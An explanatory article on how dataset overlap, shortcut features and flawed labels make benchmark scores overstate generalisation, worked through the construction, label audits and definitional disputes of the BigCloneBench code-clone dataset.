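# Why in-distribution benchmark scores overstate how well learned models generalise: dataset overlap, shortcuts and the BigCloneBench case

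## What does a benchmark score measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models. People usually take a high score to mean that a model has the ability the benchmark is named after. If a model answers 95% of the questions in a "reading comprehension" benchmark correctly, for example, they conclude that it comprehends text.

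In code clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of program code do the same job, high benchmark scores have been a poor guide to performance on other datasets. Trained detectors score about 0.95 on BigCloneBench, the most widely used dataset, as measured by F1, a measure of correctness that runs from 0 to 1. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors trained on BigCloneBench on another dataset for the same task, and some of them fell to the level of chance. *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly steep fall with a different pair of datasets. The high and low scores can both be right, because the high ones measure performance on the dataset a detector was trained on and the low ones measure performance on a different dataset.

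### Code clones

*A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) defines a clone pair as two fragments of code that are similar under some stated definition of similarity. Programmers mostly create clones by copying and pasting. This also copies any bugs, and whoever fixes one copy may not know about the other, so maintainers want a list of the clones in their code. Security teams want one too. Kitsios and colleagues describe how developers at Microsoft found a snippet that could corrupt memory, searched for its clones and found three more places with a similar fault. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues, 2026) gives copyright as a newer reason to look for clones, because language models now write code that may do the same thing as somebody's copyrighted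 code without looking like it.

Researchers sort clones into four types. Take a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def total_by_loop(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total
```

A copy with different spacing or comments is a Type-1 clone. If the copier also renames `total` to `s`, or changes a constant, the pair is Type-2. Adding, deleting or altering whole statements, for instance by inserting a line that rejects negative numbers, makes it Type-3. In a Type-4 pair the two fragments do the same or a similar job and their text is not alike:

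```python
def total_by_formula(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

Pairs like this one are semantic clones, or Type-4 clones. Roy and colleagues also include programs that do the same job in different programming languages, and code that a language model has rewritten from scratch.

Some types of clone are much harder to find than others. A tool can find Type-1 and Type-2 clones by replacing every name and constant with a placeholder and looking for identical sequences. This method fails on the loop and the formula because their code has almost no text in common. Researchers turned to learned models in the hope that, with enough training examples, a model would pick up both what code does and how it looks.

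The two functions in the example agree for every n from zero upwards, but at n = −2 the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 1. Most programmers would probably still call them clones, but under a strict definition they are not. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same thing. Kitsios and colleagues conclude that detectors can only solve the problem approximately. For the same reason, benchmark builders have no general procedure for computing the right labels, so they need a working definition and people to apply it.

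Kitsios and colleagues count two snippets as clones if they implement the same functionality, meaning a clearly definable task that takes some non-obvious code. They leave open how to classify snippets that share one behaviour and differ in others. Svajlenko and Roy report that clone experts disagree with one another, and that one expert may judge the same pair differently on different days. Experts also cannot check every pair, since even a small program with 1,244 functions has on the order of a million. The resulting labels are the benchmark's ground truth, and researchers score models against them whether or not the labels are correct.

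### Training, testing and the random split

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes splitting the data as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning relies. Developers fit the model to a training set and use a validation set to make choices that the fitting leaves open. Many clone detectors, for example, convert each function into a list of numbers, compute how similar two lists are, and label the pair a clone if the similarity is above some cutoff. Developers should choose that cutoff using the validation set. They set the test set aside until the end.

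*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme case that shows why the test set is hidden from the model. A model that stores every training example with its label gets the whole training set right but has to guess on anything new.

Most researchers assign items to the training and test sets by shuffling the pool and cutting it, which is called a random split. Kitsios and colleagues examined nine leading neural clone detectors and found that the developers had tested all of them with random splits. A score on test items that come from the same process as the training items is called an in-distribution score.

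The statistical case for this procedure assumes that the items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that knowing one item doesn't help you guess another. "Identically distributed" means that every item, in training or test, comes from the same process with the same probabilities. Shuffling makes the test set similar to the training set, but it doesn't make the pool any more like the code, mail or patients that the model will later be used on.

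### Error on P and error on Q

Call the process that produced the benchmark P. It yields pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. For a model f, define

err_P(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from P.

Now let Q be some other process, such as next year's code or another company's, and define err_Q(f) in the same way. A difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Nobody can observe err_P(f) directly. What researchers have is the share of n test items that the model got wrong, which serves as an estimate, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

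Pr( |test error − err_P(f)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the 95% margin, t = √(ln 40 / 2n). This is about 1.358/√n, the form given in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). With 10,000 test items, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A model that gets 95% of those items right therefore has an accuracy on P between 93.6% and 96.4%, at 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

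*No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out that the inequality holds for any model, whether a neural network or a lookup table, and for any training method and training set. It requires only that the test set be drawn i.i.d. from the distribution one cares about, and the inequality itself cannot guarantee this.

In practice, the conditions do not hold perfectly even for P. The model has to be fixed before anyone looks at the test results. If 1,000 models, all fixed in advance, share one test set of 10,000 items and the margin must hold for every one of them, ln 40 becomes ln 40,000 and the margin grows to 2.3 points, which is tolerable. If developers instead design each new model after seeing how the last one did on the test set, this calculation no longer applies. Dive into Deep Learning calls this problem adaptive overfitting, but adds that the worst-case theory may be too pessimistic.

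The pairs in clone data are also far from independent. A hundred functions make 4,950 pairs, and each function appears in 99 of them, so the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

The inequality applies only to P, and no value of n extends it to Q. A University of Pennsylvania lecture on distribution shift gives a crude example in which Q has the same inputs as P but the two labels are swapped. A model with 95% accuracy on P then has 5% accuracy on Q, while its test score on P is unchanged. Real shifts are rarely this extreme, but the example proves that nobody can infer accuracy on Q from accuracy on P without some assumption about how the two are related. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, begins with the same point.

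Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such an assumption has to cover. Their everyday case is a spam filter that learns from the mail of current users and then goes to a new user, whose mail is different. In their simplest theorem the error on Q is at most the sum of three quantities:

err_Q(f) ≤ err_P(f) + d(P, Q) + the disagreement between the two labelling rules

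Here d(P, Q) is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. It runs from 0 to 2. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once d reaches 1. The bound is only an upper limit, so a model may still do perfectly well on a Q that is far from P, but there is no guarantee that it will. Ben-David and colleagues also note that one cannot estimate this d reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They replace it with a narrower measure, which people can estimate by training a classifier to distinguish inputs from P from inputs from Q.

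NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which concerns the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. Margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy because they allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes, and two language models can differ significantly on one measure but not the other. Generalized accuracy is still accuracy on P, because it covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

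### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is rare. If 1 pair in 15 is a clone, a detector that always answers "no" is right 93% of the time and has never found a clone. Clone researchers therefore count hits and mistakes separately. A true positive (tp) is a clone that the detector reports, a false positive (fp) is a non-clone that it reports, and a false negative (fn) is a clone that it misses. Then

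precision = tp / (tp + fp)
recall = tp / (tp + fn)
F1 = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn)

Precision is the share of reported clones that are real, recall is the share of real clones that the detector reports, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector with very low precision gets a low F1 even if its recall is very high.

It can get further than one might think, though. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information about individual items gets its best expected F1 by answering "yes" to every one of them. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) has a similar result for many other measures: the best strategy that ignores the input is often to give the same answer every time. If a fraction b of the items are positive, always answering "yes" has precision b and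 recall 1, and so

F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

If a classifier labels every pair a clone, its F1 score, 2tp/(2tp + fp + fn), depends only on the proportion of clones in the data. On balanced data, with 500 clones among 1,000 pairs, tp is 500, fp is 500 and fn is 0, so F1 is 1,000/1,500, or 0.667. With 10 clones among 150 pairs, or 1 in 15, tp is 10, fp is 140 and fn is 0, so F1 is 20/160, or 0.125.

| Share of positives | Precision of always "yes" | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
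|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 | 0.067 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.947 | 0.9 |

All of these proportions are realistic. Clone test sets are commonly half clones and half non-clones, and Kitsios and colleagues describe OpenJudge, a dataset of C programs whose usual version is 93% non-clones, close to the 1-in-15 row. On a balanced test set, a detector that labels every pair a clone gets an F1 of about 0.66, higher than the 0.5 or so it would get by tossing a coin. A detector can therefore "fall to chance" and still score about two thirds of the maximum F1.

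The proportion of positives also affects the score of a detector that works. Suppose a detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly reports 10% of non-clones. On balanced data its F1 is 0.90. On 1,500 pairs of which 100 are clones, the same detector finds 90 clones, misses 10 and raises 140 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.545. An F1 score therefore means little without the share of positives in the data, and comparing F1 across two datasets with different shares can easily mislead.

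The 1.4-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to F1, because F1 is a ratio of counts rather than a simple average over items. An F1 score measured on a sample from P still describes performance only on P.

### Three ways for a score to mislead

Three separate problems can make a benchmark score overstate the ability that the benchmark is named after. Simple, invented examples about spam filters illustrate each one.

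Overlap means that test items, or near-copies of them, are also in the training data. Suppose a research team builds a spam filter using the pooled inboxes of many users, and splits the messages at random into training and test sets. Spammers send the same message to thousands of people, so 40% of the test messages have a copy in the training set. The filter has memorised those and classifies them all correctly. It gets 75% of the rest right, so its score is 85% (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 75). A user whose mail contains no copies of the training messages will see 75%. The score is too high for this user because the test messages were not independent of the training messages. It would be accurate if mail in real use repeated the training messages at the same rate. When benchmark items are in the text that a language model learned from, the overlap is usually called contamination.

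A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the task and fails elsewhere. Suppose the team takes its legitimate mail from one company's archive, where every message ends with the company's legal footer, and its spam from a decoy address. A filter that checks only for the footer scores 100% on the test set. At the next company, where nobody uses that footer, it blocks all the mail. No message appears twice and every label is correct, so searching for duplicates or checking the labels would not reveal the problem. The filter fails because of the distance between P and Q, the middle quantity in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

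Labels can also mean something different from what the benchmark's users assume. If the team labels a message "spam" whenever its recipient pressed the "report spam" button, the label will also cover newsletters that people signed up for and got tired of. If half the messages are labelled "spam" and a fifth of those are newsletters, a filter that recognises real spam perfectly scores 90%. A filter that has learned to predict button-pressing might score 95%, which accurately measures how well it predicts which messages people report. In the bound, this difference between reported messages and real spam is the disagreement between labelling rules, and it can be large even when the inputs in P and Q are identical.

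A dataset can have all three faults at once, and one can hide another. Removing the duplicates from the spam pool, for instance, would not remove the footer.

A larger random test set would fix none of these problems. With a million messages instead of 10,000, the 95% margin of error would shrink from 1.4 points to 0.14, but the score would only be a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. About 40% of the new test messages would still have copies in the training set, messages from the archive would still carry the footer, and users would still have pressed the button on their newsletters. BigCloneBench has more than eight million labelled clone pairs, and its size doesn't protect it from such problems either.

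## How was BigCloneBench built?

The judges who worked on BigCloneBench read about 78,000 Java methods (Java's name for functions) one at a time and decided whether each one performed a given task, such as copying a file. Software then turned their decisions into more than eight million clone pairs, so the judges never ruled on whether two pieces of code were clones of each other. Svajlenko, Islam and colleagues described this procedure in 2014 in *Towards a Big Data Curated Benchmark of Inter-Project Code Clones*, and some of them extended the dataset over the next few years.

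### Why the builders wanted to measure recall

You can measure a detector's precision by manually checking a random sample of the pairs it reports. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the clones the detector missed, so you need a list of real clones beforehand. The list can be incomplete as long as it is a fair sample, and it doesn't have to contain any non-clones.

The best-known earlier list of clones came from the output of clone detectors. In 2002 Stefan Bellon collected 325,935 pairs that six tools had reported in eight programs, spent 77 hours checking 2% of them, and ended up with 4,319 clones. The list could not include any clone that all six tools had missed. Svajlenko and colleagues argued that this made recall look too high and favoured the six tools over newer ones. Checking random pairs avoids this bias but finds very few clones. Roy and Cordy's *Benchmarks for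 Software Clone Detection* (2018) describes a project that checked 1,536 random pairs of functions and found 66 clones. The BigCloneBench team wanted a large list that did not depend on any detector, so they searched for code by what it does.

### From a code collection to tagged methods

The BigCloneBench team searched IJaDataset 2.0, a collection of code from about 25,000 open-source Java projects. It contains some 24 million methods, too many to read, so the team worked on one functionality at a time. "Copy File", for example, is the largest functionality in the finished dataset.

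After choosing a functionality that many programmers need, the team searched documentation and sites such as Stack Overflow for the usual ways to implement it. They then wrote a short specification of the minimum a method must do to qualify. For Copy File, the method only had to copy a file. They also collected exemplar functions, small working implementations that do nothing else, and added them to the code collection. Copy File has six exemplars, the shortest of which is three lines long and copies the file by calling the library function `FileUtils.copyFile`.

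The team then searched for keywords and code patterns. A method matched the Copy File search if it contained any of several names from Java libraries, such as `FileUtils.copyFile` or `transferFrom`, or if it contained both `read` and `write`. Plenty of code reads and writes without copying a file, so most of the 37,102 matches were irrelevant. The search also missed some methods that copy files, because the team had designed it around the popular ways to copy one.

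A judge then read each match next to the specification and the exemplar functions, and accepted or rejected it. One person judged all the Copy File matches, accepting 3,084 methods and rejecting 34,018. This took 134 hours, or about 13 seconds per method. At the same speed, checking the 4.8 million clone pairs this work produced would have taken about 17,000 hours. The team also hoped that judges would agree more often about whether one method meets a written specification than about whether two methods are clones.

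They could partly test that hope when they expanded the dataset to 43 functionalities. Svajlenko and Roy describe the expansion in a chapter of *Code Clone Analysis* (Inoue and Roy, 2021). Nine judges spent 514 hours tagging methods across all 43 functionalities, including the ten in the 2014 version. More than one judge tagged 9,533 of the methods, about 12% of the total, and the judges disagreed on 14.5% of those. Disagreements were settled by majority vote, and methods with tied votes were left out of the benchmark.

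Under their instructions, judges could also accept a method when the functionality was only a small part of what it did. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, quote the rule from Svajlenko's doctoral thesis that accepted methods "may exceed the specification by performing additional related or unrelated tasks". The longest method that the judge accepted for Copy File has 762 lines, and copying a file is a minor part of its work.

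### How the methods became pairs

Suppose a functionality has s exemplar functions, p accepted methods and f rejected methods. Software puts the exemplar functions and accepted methods into one group and labels every pair within it a clone:

labelled clones = (s + p)(s + p − 1) / 2

It also pairs each exemplar function with each rejected method and labels those pairs non-clones:

labelled non-clones = s × f

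For Copy File, s = 6, p = 3,084 and f = 34,018, so

labelled clones = 3,090 × 3,089 / 2 = 4,772,505
labelled non-clones = 6 × 34,018 = 204,108

The second rule uses only exemplar functions because they do nothing except copy a file, so a method that doesn't copy files can't share a functionality with them. An accepted method may do other things as well, and a rejected method might do some of those too, so we can't tell from the judge's decisions whether the two are clones.

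The first rule follows directly from a partial definition of "clone", in which two methods are clones if both contain a given functionality, whatever else they do. It can fail under a strict definition, which requires the methods to have the same main purpose. For example, one method might copy a file and then email a report, while another copies a file and then resizes a photograph. Each has something in common with the three-line exemplar function, but most programmers wouldn't call the two methods clones of each other. Katsuro Inoue's introduction to *Code Clone Analysis* notes that, depending on the kind of similarity chosen, A can be a clone of B, and B of C, without A being a clone of C.

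The first rule also multiplies mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepted one Copy File method, the software would pair it with 3,089 others and label all those pairs clones. Wrongly rejecting a method would mislabel only six pairs as non-clones, but it would also leave thousands of real clones out of the benchmark.

Svajlenko and Roy's 2020 survey lists as a possible disadvantage that the builders "do not inspect each clone pair individually". But Roy and Cordy call the result "manually validated clone pairs", which many readers have probably taken to mean that somebody looked at the pairs.

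### Which pairs have no label?

Most possible pairs fit neither rule. The 37,108 methods involved in Copy File, including the exemplar functions, can form about 688 million pairs, and fewer than 1% of them have a label:

| Pair within Copy File | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two exemplar functions or accepted methods | 4,772,505 | Clone |
| An exemplar function and a rejected method | 204,108 | Non-clone |
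| An accepted method and a rejected method | 104,911,512 | None |
| Two rejected methods | 578,595,153 | None |

Two rejected methods could easily be clones of each other. The judge decided only that neither copies a file, so both might, for instance, download a web page.

Pairs from different functionalities have no label either. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul show that some of these pairs are clones, although some researchers have made altered versions of the dataset that treat them all as non-clones. For example, BigCloneBench has both a Copy File and a Copy Directory functionality, and copying a directory involves copying the files in it. The paper reports 19 methods that judges had accepted for both, and at least 77 accepted Copy Directory methods that call a function named `copyFile`.

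The missing labels do little harm when researchers measure recall, because they only need to count how many of the labelled clones a detector reports. Precision is a different matter, because many of the reported pairs may have no label. If D is the set of reported pairs, C the set of labelled clones and N the set of labelled non-clones, all one can say for certain, taking the labels as correct, is that

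|D ∩ C| / |D| ≤ precision ≤ 1 − |D ∩ N| / |D|

Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pairs, of which 300 are labelled clones, 10 are labelled non-clones and 690 have no label. Its precision is somewhere between 30% and 99%. Svajlenko and colleagues also proposed estimating precision from the labelled pairs alone, which here gives 300/310, or 97%. This estimate is good only if the proportion of clones is the same among the unlabelled pairs as among the labelled ones, and there's no particular reason to expect that. In their 2021 chapter, Svajlenko and Roy say that the non-clones in benchmarks are typically too few and too similar to one another for estimating precision, and they recommend checking a random sample of the detector's output by hand.

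F1 combines precision and recall, so it has the same problem. In the largest published version of BigCloneBench, 97% of the labelled pairs are clones. A detector that classified them all as clones would have an F1 of 0.98. Researchers who want a meaningful F1 therefore have to choose their own mix of clones and non-clones, and the score depends on their choice.

### Sorting the clones by textual similarity

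In the last step, software sorts the labelled clones into types. It removes comments, standardises the formatting and replaces names and constants with placeholders, which is enough to identify the Type-1 and Type-2 pairs.

For every other pair, the software counts the lines that the two methods share after these changes and divides by the length of the longer method. Later versions repeat the calculation with tokens, the individual words and symbols of the code, and use the lower of the two results. Pairs with at least 90% similarity are "very strongly Type-3", those with 70% to 90% are "strongly Type-3", and those with 50% to 70% are "moderately Type-3". Pairs below 50% are "weakly Type-3 or Type-4", or WT3/T4. This class has a double name because researchers don't agree on how different two methods must be before a pair stops being Type-3.

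Similarity is measured relative to the length of the longer method, so if one method is more than twice as long as the other, fewer than half of the longer method's lines can have a match and the pair has to be WT3/T4. This is true even if the longer method contains an exact copy of the shorter one. For example, the 762-line Copy File method and the three-line exemplar function can't be more than 0.4% similar.

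So WT3/T4 can contain pairs of methods that do the same job in different ways, which is what most people mean by semantic clones, and also pairs in which a long method includes a small task that the other method performs too. Textual similarity doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of pair. This matters because WT3/T4 makes up 95% of the labelled clones in the largest published version (8,498,894 of 8,915,130).

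### Versions and sizes

Published counts for BigCloneBench differ, so a count means little unless you know which version it refers to.

| Version | Functionalities | Labelled clones | Labelled non-clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2014 | 10 | 6,164,953 | 258,574 |
| Snapshot used in 2015 | 43 | 7,868,560 | not stated |
| Later release with BigCloneEval | 43 | 8,375,313 | not stated |
| Svajlenko's thesis, 2018 | 43 | 8,915,130 | 288,367 |

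In 2016 the builders released BigCloneEval, a program that automates measuring recall. The 43-functionality counts differ partly because of filtering. Svajlenko and Roy's *Evaluating Clone Detection Tools with BigCloneBench* (2015) used only clones of at least 6 lines and 50 tokens and left out very long source files. The shortest Copy File exemplar function would not pass that filter. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also found that the downloadable data files differ slightly from the numbers in the papers. The 2021 chapter gives "nearly 29 thousand" non-clones, which is probably a mistake for about 288,000.

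The functionalities vary greatly in size. In the 2014 version, Copy File supplies 77% of the labelled clones and 79% of the labelled non-clones. In the version with 43 functionalities, its shares are 54% and 71%, calculated from the counts in the thesis. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul report that eight functionalities account for over 90% of the labelled clones, while the 22 smallest account for less than 1% in total.

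The pairing formula causes much of this imbalance because the number of clones grows roughly with the square of the number of methods. In the 2014 version, Copy File has about half of the accepted methods but more than three quarters of the clones. Another functionality, which handles selection events in a graphics library, has 10 accepted methods and one exemplar function, and these form only 55 clones.

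A single recall figure for the whole benchmark therefore mostly measures how well a detector finds code that copies files. In the thesis version, a tool that found every Copy File clone and no others would have a recall of 54%. BigCloneEval also reports recall for each functionality, which makes such a failure easy to see. A random sample of 1,000 labelled clones would have the same imbalance, with about 535 from Copy File.

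### What did the builders intend it for?

According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, BigCloneBench was originally meant to evaluate detectors of Type-1, Type-2 and Type-3 clones and "has not been intended for semantic clone detection".

The builders' own publications contradict this. Their 2014 paper gives large-scale clone detection as the main use, but it also calls the benchmark "ideal for evaluating semantic clone detectors" and says they knew of no other benchmark for such tools. In 2018 Roy and Cordy included Type-4 detectors among those BigCloneBench can evaluate, and the 2020 survey says the builders designed it for both syntactic and semantic detection.

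The 2014 paper discusses using the data to evaluate detectors and doesn't propose training them on it. But Roy and Cordy suggested that machine learning could use a large sample of validated pairs, "as in BigCloneBench", to learn to classify new ones. The 2021 chapter mentions, without objection, that other researchers had adopted the dataset for training.

I think the more important disagreement is over the word "semantic".

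The 2020 survey uses the partial definition, describing BigCloneBench's semantic clones as pairs that "share functionality". Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul use the strict one, which requires the two methods to have the same main functionality. They also point out that the 2014 paper is inconsistent, because it defines Type-4 clones as code that implements "the same functionality" but builds the benchmark using a much weaker requirement. They are right, and their objection to the labels holds whatever the builders intended. The labels can fairly test a detector that looks for any shared task, but not one that looks for methods with the same purpose.

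The builders had accepted part of this criticism by 2021. In their chapter, they wrote that pairs which share only a piece of functionality suit some uses, such as code search, but "may be undesirable" for others. They planned to ask judges whether the functionality was each method's primary purpose, so that users could exclude methods for which it was not. They added that the problem had not affected their own tests of detectors for near-identical code, which concentrated on pairs with at least 50% textual similarity, a range that excludes all of WT3/T4.

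A year later, in *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning* (2022), Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul called for researchers to stop using the dataset as ground truth for learning code similarity. In the IEEE workshop proceedings (2022), that paper is directly followed by a retrospective and roadmap by Svajlenko and Roy. Roy later co-wrote *On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection* (Pinku, Mondal and Roy, 2024), which questions how suitable BigCloneBench is for judging deep-learning detectors.

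## Are BigCloneBench's clone labels correct?

Most of the labels are wrong if two methods must have the same main purpose to count as clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked a random sample from WT3/T4, the class of low-similarity pairs that makes up about 95% of the labelled clones, and estimated that 94% of the pairs in that class fail this test. Many more of the labels are correct under the partial definition, which requires only that both methods contain the named functionality. But Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also found many methods that don't seem to contain it.

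### The two audits

The same two researchers first checked the labels in 2022, in *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning*, and reported that 86% of a sample of WT3/T4 pairs were not clones. Kitsios and colleagues describe that sample as 100 pairs from the Copy File functionality, so it could not show whether the other 42 functionalities had the same problem.

The later audit covers all 43 functionalities. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew their sample from the 8,381,611 WT3/T4 pairs in the downloadable release in which judges had accepted both methods. This excludes pairs with an exemplar function, about 0.5% of the class. They sampled pairs from each functionality in proportion to its size, then added one pair for each of the 20 functionalities too small to get any, for a total of 406 pairs.

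Both authors independently read the two complete methods in every pair, along with the functionality's specification. For each method, they recorded whether the functionality was its main purpose, a minor part of it, incomplete, part of a test, or missing. They then decided whether the two methods performed the same task overall, which required more than sharing a minor task.

Both authors agreed that 23 of the pairs were clones and 341 were not. They disagreed about the other 42, discussed each one, and accepted 4 as clones. The final count was 27 clones and 379 non-clones, so 93.3% of the sampled labels were wrong. Weighting each functionality by its true share of the pairs gives 93.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.5% to 96.2%.

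The table has four examples of methods that BigCloneBench counts as clones of each other. The first comes from Kitsios and colleagues and the rest from the audit.

| Two methods labelled as clones | Clones under the partial definition? | Clones under the strict definition? |
|---|---|---|
| One copies a file. The other copies a file and also imports a certificate into a Java key store. | Yes | No |
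| One puts the files of a directory into a ZIP archive. The other builds a launch package around one particular file, with size and checksum data. | Yes | No |
| One computes the distances between some points. The other generates a random graph. | No | No |
| Both compute an MD5 hash, but they differ in text encoding, logging and error handling. | Yes | Yes |

In the third and worst example, the original judges had accepted both methods for "Transpose a Matrix", although neither transposes a matrix. The pairing rule then labelled them as clones of each other and of every method that does transpose one.

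Copy File supplies just over half of the sample:

| Functionality | Pairs checked | Real clones (strict definition) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy File | 211 | 10 |
| Zip Files | 44 | 0 |
| Secure Hash | 37 | 9 |
| Download From Web | 18 | 0 |
| Instantiate Using Reflection | 17 | 0 |
| The other 38 functionalities | 79 | 8 |

Leaving Copy File out makes little difference, since 178 of the remaining 195 labels (91%) are still wrong. The figures for individual functionalities are much less certain because 28 of the 43 have only one pair in the sample.

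Some evidence suggests that clone labels are more accurate for small, self-contained algorithms. In the audit, the single pairs for Fibonacci, greatest common divisor (GCD) and shuffling an array were all real clones, although the one for bubble sort was not. Kitsios and colleagues checked the GCD and Test Palindrome pairs in one of their own test sets and found every clone label correct under the strict definition. They suggest that programmers tend to write such algorithms as standalone methods, whereas copying a file is usually one step in a longer task. A test set that weights every functionality equally might therefore have fewer wrong labels. The unweighted mean of the audit's 43 error rates is 84%, but this figure is very rough because many of the rates come from a single pair.

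### How far can the audit be trusted?

The auditors were already known critics of the dataset, and they list their own bias as a threat to the study. They also settled 38 of their 42 disagreements against BigCloneBench's label. When they counted all 42 as clones instead, the estimate fell to 84.4%, so the main finding doesn't depend on how they settled those disagreements.

Their agreement with each other is harder to interpret. On the 386 pairs of the proportional sample, they gave the same answer 90.2% of the time. But two people who both say "not a clone" nearly every time will often agree by luck, here 81.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this:

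kappa = (0.902 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.818) ≈ 0.46

By the usual convention this is only "moderate" agreement. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to one answer being very common. It gives 0.88, or "almost perfect" agreement. The raw counts are probably more informative than either measure. Of the 406 pairs, 65 got a clone label from at least one author, and only 23 got one from both. The two authors agreed that most pairs are not clones, but often disagreed about which ones are.

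More than half of the disagreements (22 of 42) came from Secure Hash, where methods may do the same job with different algorithms or output formats. The ZIP example in the table is similarly hard to judge, because how similar two purposes are depends on how broadly you describe them. It is one of five pairs that the authors rejected even though each author had marked the functionality as the main purpose of both methods. But counting all five as clones would only lower the error rate in the sample from 93.3% to 92.1%.

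The authors also compared their answers with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model (August 2024 version). They gave it both methods in each pair and asked whether the two achieve the same result or perform the same task. They left out BigCloneBench's label, the functionality's name and the rule about main purposes. Based on the majority answer from five runs, GPT-4o classified 385 of the 406 pairs as not similar and agreed with the authors on 394 (97%).

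That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "not similar" would have matched the authors on 93% of pairs. GPT-4o agreed on 18 of the 27 pairs that the authors had called clones. The comparison is still useful as a test of the definition, because it suggests that an ordinary description of what it means to do the same task is enough to reject most of these pairs, without a special rule about main purposes.

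The authors then read GPT-4o's explanations for the 12 mismatches and changed two of their own labels, which raised the estimate to 94.1%. For example, they had missed a logical error in one of the palindrome methods. They don't treat this as independent confirmation, since they saw the model's reasons before reconsidering.

In a separate test, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul used seven embedding models, which turn each piece of code into a list of numbers so that similar code should get similar lists. For each dataset, they measured how often a labelled clone pair got a higher similarity than a labelled non-clone pair. Guessing would give 0.5. A balanced version of BigCloneBench scored between 0.73 and 0.81, depending on the model, while six other datasets scored above 0.93.

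This fits with BigCloneBench having many wrong labels, but the paper notes that the dataset might also just be harder. That is quite plausible, because BigCloneBench's labelled non-clones all matched a keyword search for the functionality and so may look like clones, while most of the comparison datasets use solutions to different contest problems as non-clones. *CodeWalk* (2026) provides some further evidence of wrong labels. It reports that most of a sample of labelled clones behaved differently when run, although identical behaviour is a stricter requirement than either definition.

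### Did the audit use the wrong definition?

Kitsios and colleagues argue that much of the dispute is about what "clone" means. BigCloneBench uses a partial definition, under which a method that copies a file locally and one that uploads a file to an FTP server are clones. The audits use a strict definition, so they were bound to reject such pairs. The strict definition also doesn't specify what counts as a method's "main" purpose. The right definition may depend on what a developer wants the detector for.

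They also came across the problem in their own experiments. They had trained a version of ASTNN, a neural clone detector, with contrastive learning, which pushes the representations of clones together and those of non-clones apart. They trained it on other functionalities and tested it on Copy File pairs. Judged by the labels, the ordinary ASTNN got 40 pairs right that the new version got wrong. In 37 of these, the new version had classified a pair labelled "clone" as a non-clone. The researchers read the 37 pairs and found that 33 were not clones under the strict definition, so the new version had classified those 33 correctly by that definition.

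Kitsios and colleagues conclude that this version had learned a stricter definition of a clone. The count of 33 out of 37 is weak evidence for that. In the audit, 201 of the 211 Copy File labels failed the strict definition, so 37 labelled clones chosen at random would include about 35 failures. A detector that rejected Copy File pairs at random would therefore do about as well. Stronger evidence would be needed to show that the new version had learned the strict definition, namely that it accepts real clones more often than mislabelled ones. Kitsios and colleagues also offer as evidence that the new version beat the old one on GCD and Test Palindrome, where the labels are correct under both definitions.

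Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul accept that the right boundary depends on the task. A tool that finds every method containing a given operation could be useful, and BigCloneBench's labels might be a starting point for testing one. But they argue that someone would first have to show that developers need such a tool and then check the labels for that purpose. BigCloneBench's definition of a Type-4 clone is also stricter than its labels. In their literature review, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found no paper that used WT3/T4 on the understanding that sharing a minor task was enough to make two methods clones.

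I find this reply convincing for the published claims. Researchers who claim to have detected code that does the same thing can't defend that claim by switching to a weaker definition afterwards.

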